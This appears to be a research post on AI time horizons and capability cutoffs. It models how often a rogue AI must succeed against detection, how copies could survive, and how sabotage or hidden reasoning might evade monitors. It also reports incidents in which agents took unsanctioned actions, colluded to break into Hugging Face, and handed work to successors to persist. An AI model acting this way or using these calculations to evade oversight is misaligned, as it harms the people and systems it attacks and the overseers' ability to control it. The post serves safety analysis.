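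Any 99% horizon in a forecast or safety case is therefore extrapolated from results at much lower success rates. The extrapolation depends on a slope that METR can't measure well for any one model, and on a choice between curves that can't be made from the data.

### How people score on the same tasks

People often fail METR's tasks too. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks that take a minute or more, and in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take 30 seconds or less. METR bases its task lengths only on successful attempts, so a two-hour task is one that took two hours for the people who completed it, and quite possibly a good share of those who tried it failed.

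Ord estimates from METR's chart of human results that people succeed at about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and people would succeed only 0.4% of the time. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for 6 hours, so human results are even further from a constant hazard rate than he says.

This might mean that people are better at catching and repairing their mistakes, as Ord and Hamilton suggest. A more mundane explanation is that the chart combines people of different ability, and the better ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks. METR's pay scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early, and Kwa says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Failures that don't depend on task length flatten the curve and lower the shape parameter.

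If the human shape parameter of 0.37 is taken literally, a person with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds. The last figure is absurd, since a professional programmer can be trusted with a one-second task. The calculation extrapolates failures caused by quitting and confusion to task lengths where they hardly apply. A 99% horizon of a few seconds for an AI system is suspect for the same reason.

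METR's contractors are a poor standard for near-certain success because they worked alone on unfamiliar problems, whereas people in real jobs reach high reliability with colleagues, reviews and second attempts. Barry mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. A 99.9% cutoff allows only 1 failure in 1,000, so it would require an AI system to be more reliable on any task than a person working alone is on the simplest ones.

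## How often would a dangerous AI system have to succeed?

A success rate of 5% can be enough for serious harm if an AI system can retry without limit. A system that has to keep running for a year while people try to shut it down needs about a 99.8% chance of getting through each day to have an even chance of lasting the year. The success rate that matters therefore depends on how much a failure sets the system back, which varies too much between threats for one figure, such as 50%, to apply to all of them.

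### When failures cost nothing

Suppose each attempt at a harmful act succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent, and failures have no consequences. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. At a 50% success rate, five attempts are enough to reach 95%, and at 1% it takes about 300. Attempts can also be cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for one OpenAI model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Sixty runs at that price would cost about $10,000.

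An AI system can complete much longer tasks if a low success rate is acceptable. On a logistic curve with a slope of b = 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 5% of the time at tasks of about 480 hours, or nearly three work-months. With a constant hazard rate, it would succeed 5% of the time at tasks of 69 hours. So if 5% is enough, an act becomes feasible when the 50% horizon is somewhere between a thirtieth and a quarter of the act's length. A cutoff set at the act's full length would be reached two to five doublings too late.

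### When someone may notice a failure

Real attempts often carry some risk of exposure. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort, for instance because a security team notices it and shuts the system down. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the effort with probability (1 − p)q, or fails unnoticed and leaves the system free to try again. Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the chance of succeeding before detection is

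P = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

| Success rate per attempt | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 80% | over 99% | 98% | 89% |

Good monitoring matters most against unreliable systems. Raising q from 1% to 50% cuts the chance of eventual success from 84% to 10% for a system that succeeds 5% of the time, but only from over 99% to 89% for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

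The same formula gives the success rate a system needs. For a 95% chance of succeeding before detection, it must succeed in about 16% of attempts if q is 1%, and in about 90% if q is 50%.

The formula puts no limit on the number of attempts, but adding one makes little difference here. With p = 5%, q = 1% and a limit of 60 attempts, the chance of success falls only from 84% to 82%. Keeping q constant is a more serious simplification, because defenders who find traces of one failed attempt may watch more closely for the next. The formula also assumes that only failed attempts risk detection, although defenders might interrupt an attack that is going well.

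### When the system has to last

If a system has to avoid a fatal mistake every day, its chance of lasting d days is its daily survival rate raised to the power d. A daily rate of 99% gives it about a 3% chance of lasting a year, 99.9% gives it about 69%, and 99.99% gives it about 96%. The system has an even chance of lasting 69 days at 99% and almost two years at 99.9%.

A system that copies itself can lose many copies and still survive. A copy with a daily survival rate of 99% lasts 100 days on average. In the simplest model, copies replicate and fail independently at constant rates. If each copy sets up an average of two working successors in its lifetime, a single original has a 50% chance of starting a line that never dies out. If the average is one or fewer, the line is certain to die out eventually. A replicating system could therefore survive without extremely reliable copies, as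 long as it replaces them faster than it loses them and the discovery of one doesn't expose the rest.

### Matching success rates to threats

An AI system attempting a single damaging act comes closest to being able to retry without penalty, especially if any of many targets would do. This fits a guess by a commenter on *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* that systems with low reliability might still manage a worldwide wave of cyberattacks. The arithmetic supports this guess for each separate attack, but less so for a coordinated campaign, which could fail if one early mistake alerted everyone else.

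METR expected that rogue replication would require high reliability because people would be trying to catch the system. In the formulas, such opponents raise q and make the risk recur every day. The argument is convincing for one system or a few copies with nowhere else to go. It is weaker for a system that already has many independent copies, but such a system would first have to survive the early days, when losing one copy could end the attempt.

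Sabotage may require a low or a high success rate. A failed attempt to slip a flaw into a company's code might look like an ordinary programming mistake, in which case the system could try again at little risk. But small risks add up over a long campaign. If each job carried a 1% chance of exposure, a system would complete 100 jobs undetected only 37% of the time.

METR doubted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had sabotaged its tests in any sophisticated way, partly because of the model's low reliability. It thought the model's 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours, and it cited evidence that the best agents were bad at hiding sophisticated reasoning from monitors. In earlier work, a monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. At that rate, a model that reasoned this way on two independent occasions would escape notice both times in only 4% of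 cases. This is a reasonable argument against prolonged deception, but it is much weaker against brief sabotage, which a model with a horizon of less than two hours might well manage.

How much a failure slows automated AI R&D depends mostly on how easily someone can recognise it. If a program can check the result, a model can try many times and keep the attempt that works. If only a researcher can tell a good result from a bad one, every failure takes up the researcher's time, so a tenfold speed-up requires a high success rate.

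### When copies share their errors

The figure of 95% for 60 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to have the same weaknesses. As GPT-5's results showed, a model can fail at some tasks on every attempt.

Suppose a system has a 5% success rate because it always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the others. Sixty attempts on one randomly chosen target then have a 5% chance of at least one success, instead of the 95% chance they would have if the attempts were independent. If half the targets are impossible and the system has a 10% chance per attempt against each of the others, the chance is about 50%. But one attempt on each of 60 different randomly chosen targets has about a 95% chance of at least one success in both cases. Weaknesses shared across attempts therefore protect a particular target much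 better than they protect the public from a system that attacks many different targets.

Detection of one copy can also affect the others. If 60 copies run at once and each has a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. A single software fix could then shut out every copy, removing the advantage of having many.

Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker. If agents pass on what they learn, a failed attempt may make the next one more likely to succeed, and the formula for independent attempts would then understate the danger.

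### Harm without certainty in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how often models can complete simulated attacks on company networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview completed one such attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

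These rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. The 95% interval is about 7–65% for 3 successes and 26–88% for 6, so the apparent doubling could be chance. Even a rate near 7% would be worrying if failed attempts had no consequences for the system. A model with a low overall success rate can still be very reliable at each step. The first simulated attack has 32 steps, and if every step were equally likely to succeed, completing all of them 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% on each.

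These results give an estimate of p but not q, because the networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A model with a 30% success rate would have succeeded before detection 46% of the time if half of all failures had ended the effort, and 30% of the time if every failure had ended it.

By December, two newer models had solved a harder simulation with stronger security controls. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate below 99% with 95% confidence would take about 300 successes in a row.

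AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to the attack, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

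GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and zero on those in the "elite" class. On a separate set of 22 smaller challenges, the model solved 20 at least once. The number solved at least once is the relevant result when failures have no consequences, but the average success rate matters more when a failure has serious ones. Repeated attempts make no difference against the best-protected targets if a model has no chance of succeeding against them.

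In July 2026, AI agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Several cases came close to causing harm, though, and alert people prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

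These counts don't give a success rate for harmful acts. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. Even if all 19 had been independent attempts at serious harm and had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 15%, which would give 20 attempts a 96% chance of at least one success. The test conditions were also unusually permissive, and AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The behaviour may be becoming more common, since AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

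Earlier in July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had contacted one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so only a small share had to make contact for a real break-in to follow.

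The 700 agents did not act independently. Once one agent had found an opening and another had confirmed it, over 90% of the 533 agents then active quickly joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so an individual failure did the group little harm and could even help it. But the agents also shared a mistaken belief about how the test scored them, which had helped to motivate the attack, and the break-in produced little that helped them cheat the test.

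### Surviving afterwards

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that AI agents can do damage without being individually reliable, but much weaker evidence about whether they could survive on their own. The agents ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in the attack on 12 July to a lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Axios reports that one agent whose computing budget was running low passed its work to a successor with a larger budget. This is a simple form of persistence, but the successor also depended on OpenAI's resources.

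The agents in AISI's incident lasted from 25 July until the alert on 28 July, after which AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Neither incident required the agents to pay for their own computers or to keep going after someone had decided to shut them down. The agents also appear to have been trying to complete or cheat on their assigned tasks rather than to become independent, so the fact that they didn't become independent is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

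Experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, come closer to rogue replication. The best models' success rate at hacking into another computer and copying an AI system onto it rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Palisade used these results in a simulation that produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulation assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade calls the figure an upper limit.

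The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly doubts that such copying would go unnoticed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he points out that each new copy could mean sending about 100 gigabytes through a company's network. If he is right, successful attempts risk exposure as well as failed ones, so a high success rate doesn't remove that risk. If each successful copy had a 10% chance of being discovered, ten would all go unnoticed only about 35% of the time.

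Making a copy is also only the first step in rogue replication, and the 81% figure doesn't measure how long a copy would survive if people were searching for it. To show with 95% confidence that a system had a daily survival rate of at least 99.9%, a tester would need about 3,000 days of operation without a loss. That is eight years for one copy, or a month for 100 copies whose losses were independent. The two July incidents provide only a few days of evidence, and for most of that time nobody was trying to remove the agents.

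## Do horizons measured on software tests hold in real work?

An AI system's horizon appears to be many times longer on software tests than on the research AI companies give it. A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures for October 2026 puts its agents' 50% horizon on the company's own research at a little over two hours. One outside estimate puts their 80% horizon on that research at 16 minutes, while extrapolating from benchmark scores gives nearly nine hours. Differences in how people count hours and define success probably explain much of this gap. In hacking, there may be little or no gap.

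### What OpenAI counted

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Researchers had delegated these tasks during their work, and an agent succeeded only if it finished without human intervention.

OpenAI had described its method in September. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts records of agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a human would take. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably makes the success rates too high if agents do worse on work that is hard to check. The November figures come from an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so they are not a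 direct continuation of the September series.

Success varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some broader categories may overlap with narrower ones.

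| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate depends on what researchers delegate. Suppose a company delegates only monitoring and serving code to its agents, which succeed at the rates in the table. If monitoring grows from 30% of the tasks to 60%, the overall rate rises from 41% to 57%, although the agents are no better at either job. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so its figures don't isolate the improvement in the models. The figures could also understate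 that improvement, if researchers gave better agents harder work.

### Turning the rates into horizons

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of the horizon. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, can serve as their typical task lengths. Over this one doubling in length, the October success rate falls from 46% to 35%, which gives a slope of b = 0.46 on METR's logistic curve. On that curve, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

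In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve gives a success rate of about 17% on three-workday tasks. Both can be true, because a system can do some tasks of a given length while failing at most of them.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also arrives at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because he adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks from some researchers and for failures in some of the agents' tools. He gives about 9 minutes for Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period.

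Naam compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending that trend to newer models gives horizons of about 8.8 hours, 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, and 6.2 hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam finds a gap of more than 100 times for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

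A factor of nearly three in the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolating with a rule about index scores rather than from a measured horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, is only about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. This comparison is imperfect because it sets a spring model from one company against autumn work at another, and newer models would probably score higher. The gap is probably also smaller at a 50% success rate, because the October curve is flatter than the one for METR's tasks. Its 50% horizon is about eight times its 80% horizon, compared with about five times for METR's tasks, so a 33-fold gap at 80% would be about 20-fold at 50%.

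### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The widening matters more to his case than the gap's size. He points out that a constant gap would only delay the forecasts, since even a 100-fold difference is just seven doublings under exponential growth. The commentator Richard Hanania has since cited Naam's chart as a reason to doubt that such trends point to very short timelines.

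OpenAI's published rates give less support to a widening gap than to a wide one. The March rates of 23% and 13% imply a steeper curve than the October rates do. If each month has its own slope, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. If both months share an average slope, the results are different:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
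|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 4.1-fold |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 min | 28 min | 4.1-fold |

According to iXBT, models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. At that rate, if the horizon doubles with every five points, the extrapolated benchmark horizon would have grown 3.8-fold in the same seven months. The gap at the 80% success rate nearly tripled with separate slopes but hardly changed with a shared slope.

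On METR's own data, curves with a shared slope predicted results better than curves with separate slopes. That is some reason to prefer the last two rows, though OpenAI's tasks may behave differently. Naam had more data than these four rates, because OpenAI's charts track several ranges of task length month by month. But an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far below the shorter range's lower limit of two hours, so a small change in slope changes the estimate a lot. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

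### Why agents do worse at work

METR's contractors worked on unfamiliar code and took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimated times are for a researcher who knows the company's systems, a 16-minute task there might take a contractor between about 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between two- and seven-fold. Familiarity with the code is probably the largest single cause of the gap, but this is uncertain because OpenAI's September description of its method refers only to the time "a human" would take. Naam accepts that METR's task lengths might be up to ten times too long for experts, but argues that the gap is larger than that.

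Researchers also write requests differently from METR, which gives the model complete instructions because nobody will be there to answer questions. A researcher can type one sentence and clarify it later, and under OpenAI's definition that clarification may count as an intervention. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unassisted successes cut the success rate in that range by more than half. Some of these interventions will have rescued a failing agent, while others will have supplied a fact missing from the request.

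The missing context can be hard to write down. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes the same pattern in a 2025 OpenAI test of office work. Models came close to human performance when the prompt contained the task and all its background, but appeared to do less well in jobs that depend on long-standing relationships or on guessing what a client really wants. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a company's in-house research still includes much of this kind of work.

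Automatic scoring is another reason these horizons can overstate real-world ability. Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that AI companies train extensively on problems that a program can mark. He thinks METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than those training problems to avoid any overstatement, and that this would be hard. *How to game the METR plot* adds that most of the original tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours were security puzzles or machine learning exercises, and that a developer could easily buy or generate training data for them. At work, no program catches every mistake. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company that seemingly finished work could contain errors that took substantial effort to correct.

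The choice of tasks can bias both measurements. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two, and Kwa acknowledges that this could distort the results. OpenAI's researchers delegate the tasks they expect to be worth delegating, so the company's figures leave out work they would never give an agent. The agents' horizon across all AI research is therefore probably shorter than the October rates suggest.

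### Witkin's case against the chart

Before OpenAI published any of these rates, Witkin argued that METR's tasks were too artificial to support conclusions about real work. The tasks are solitary and automatically scored. By METR's own account, they also rarely require careful use of limited resources, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that stay the same unless the model changes them. METR also scored its tasks of a minute or more on 16 signs of "messiness". No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result.

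The 30% figure is now weak evidence about current systems, because it comes from the March 2025 paper, when the best models had 50% horizons of about an hour. It also doesn't show that messiness caused the failures, unless the messy tasks were no longer than the tidy ones. But OpenAI's figures support the broader prediction, since its agents do much worse on everyday research than test scores suggest.

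Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of METR's longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could have memorised parts of these, which would lengthen their measured horizons by an unknown amount. Kwa's note doesn't address leaked solutions. OpenAI's in-house work has less of this problem because much of it is new and private.

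Witkin's objection to how METR paid people is less convincing. He argues that paying contractors $50 to $100 an hour rewarded them for working slowly. But they could also earn a bonus for succeeding and a larger one for being the fastest. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would get $150 extra for succeeding and $300 more for being the fastest. Two unnecessary hours would earn them another $150, but so would two hours on the next task. Working slowly would earn a contractor more only if they had nothing else to do and little hope of being the fastest.

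In response to the wider criticism, Kwa agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real ones and that a 50% horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. He also writes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. He bases his defence on the long-run growth rate, so Witkin is still largely right about absolute lengths.

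### Different skills, different horizons

Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method outside software, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes on visual computer use. He estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

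Length can be a poor guide to difficulty within software too. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success, even though higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. Kwa says he still doesn't know why success doesn't fall with length there.

Personal administration remains difficult even for the strongest agents. ShellBench, a test from late 2026, gives agents multi-step errands across emails, calendars and receipts, with outdated information and phishing messages mixed in. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. ShellBench doesn't convert its scores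 into human hours, so they don't give a horizon, but they show that agents are unreliable at errands a self-sufficient AI system might have to run for itself.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's results give no sign that horizons are 20 or 30 times shorter than on METR's tasks. Its two results on AISI's simulated 20-hour attack were 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts. A system with a 16-hour software horizon and a slope of b = 0.6 would be expected to complete a 20-hour task about 45% of the time, which lies between those results. A system with the 2-hour-13-minute horizon from OpenAI's research would succeed about 19% of the time and would have less than a 1% chance of six or more successes in ten. Attacks on actively defended networks may be harder.

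A likely reason is that hacking gives clear feedback. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer, and developers can train models on many similar problems. An attacker is also usually a newcomer to the target's systems, so the difference between newcomers and insiders matters less.

### What the gap does to a cutoff

The gap is a reason to set some benchmark cutoffs higher. Suppose agents would become dangerous once they could do tasks in a company's own research that take its staff a 40-hour work-week. With a 33-fold gap, the matching cutoff on a software benchmark would be 1,320 hours, or nearly eight work-months. If the work-week is instead measured in a newcomer's hours, it already includes much of this correction, and the remaining two-to-sevenfold gap gives a cutoff of about 70 to 260 hours. Both conversions rest on the untested assumption that a ratio found on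 tasks of minutes or hours also holds for tasks of weeks.

A company could instead set its cutoff in terms of its own work, for example an 80% success rate on unassisted work-day research tasks. That would avoid having to convert software test results into real-work terms, but the company would decide what counts as a task, an intervention and a success, and a change of method could alter the result even if the models stayed the same. To check the result, outsiders would need much more data than companies now publish. Naam praises OpenAI for its openness and criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable figures.

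Agents' struggles with office work don't justify raising the cutoffs for threats that depend mainly on hacking. A system can break into a badly protected network without understanding a company's research plans or managing someone's calendar, and incidents in 2026 showed that agents could already do real damage. The case of rogue replication is more mixed. It might require visual computer use, dealing with strangers and paying bills on time, so the weakest necessary skill could limit the whole operation. But a system might avoid some of these weaknesses, for instance by renting servers through a programming interface instead of a website.

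For AI R&D automation, a horizon cutoff could be reached too late to serve as a warning, because research can speed up while in-house horizons are still short. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. People can split the work into pieces, run several agents at once and fix their mistakes, so even unreliable agents can contribute a lot. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This standard is much looser than OpenAI's unassisted success, but probably a better guide to how much work people have handed over.

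OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of productivity, and 1.7 is far below METR's tenfold threshold. But the answers suggest that agents with an 80% horizon of perhaps 16 minutes already matter a great deal to their users.

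How much those agents speed up AI progress is harder to say. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to

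labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone would require about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power grows as fast as labour, doubling both is enough, so AI has to supply much less of the increase. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

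## How far does the choice of cutoff move the estimated date?

At a 50% success rate, moving the cutoff from a work-week to a work-year delays the estimated date by nearly two years if time horizons double every four months, and by more than three years if they double every seven. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds at least two more years at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one. These delays are calculated on the assumption that growth stays exponential.

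### From a ratio to a delay

When horizons grow exponentially, the time between reaching one cutoff and reaching another depends only on the ratio between them:

delay = doubling time × log₂(new cutoff / old cutoff)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two cutoffs gives the number of doublings between them. A work-month is about 4.2 times as long as a work-week, or 2.1 doublings, so AI would reach the work-month cutoff 8 months later at a four-month doubling time and 14 months later at a seven-month one. Choosing a cutoff of 200 hours instead of 150 makes little difference, because it would move the date by no more than three months.

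The same formula gives the time it would take to get from a measured horizon to a cutoff. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, and dates both to April 2026. The last three rows start from a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, which is calculated from the 50% horizon by assuming a constant hazard rate. The resulting dates are not forecasts.

| Cutoff | Doublings left | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
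|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week at 50% | 1.3 | 5 months (September 2026) | 9 months (January 2027) |
| Work-month at 50% | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| Work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Work-week at 80% | 3.7 | 15 months (July 2027) | 26 months (June 2028) |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |
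| Work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 37 months (May 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |
| Work-week at 99% | 7.4 | 30 months (October 2028) | 52 months (August 2030) |
| Work-month at 99% | 9.5 | 38 months (June 2029) | 66 months (October 2031) |
| Work-year at 99% | 13.1 | 52 months (August 2030) | 92 months (December 2033) |

The success rate moves the estimated date about as much as the task length does. The date for work-week tasks at 99% is slightly later than the date for work-year tasks at 50%, although a work-week is only a fiftieth as long. The other two curves for converting success rates make the 99% dates later still. The logistic curve adds 6 months at the faster pace and 11 at the slower, and the Weibull curve adds 10 and 18.

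September 2026 has already passed. If time horizons double every four months, the best models reached a 50% time horizon of one work-week before METR had published a measurement that could show it. METR's June results for GPT-5.6 Sol neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating.

Errors in the starting time horizon move the dates by months. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. At a four-month doubling time, starting from 55 hours would make every 50% date 7 months earlier, and starting from 8.5 hours would make each 4 months later. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by about 5 months at the four-month doubling time and 8 months at the slower one.

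### Four months or seven

The seven-month figure describes the whole period since 2019. METR puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months. The estimate did not change when METR moved to TH1.1, but METR had to keep its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it had not retested any model from before 2023. A straight line also fitted the points slightly less well than before. Using 196 days instead of seven months would make the estimated date for work-year tasks at 50% success about 4 months earlier.

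Doubling-time estimates of around four months come from shorter, more recent periods. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, gives four months for the trend since 2024 and calculates that systems would do month-long software tasks by the end of 2027 if that trend continued. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR says horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 4 would bring the work-month date at 50% success forward by only six weeks.

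The choice between a doubling time of four months and one of seven depends partly on which years are treated as typical. The long-run trend gives a lot of weight to progress between very weak models, while the recent trend is based on fewer models, the newest of which METR can measure only roughly. Comparing two successive releases is a particularly unreliable way to estimate the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. That is a doubling every two months, but most of the difference from the trend could be noise.

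METR could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its guesses for how long the longer tasks take humans are systematically too high or too low, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. An error that was constant across all tasks would not change the growth rate, but this one would mainly affect the newest models, since they are the ones that complete long tasks. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis offers some reassurance, since the doubling time changed only slightly.

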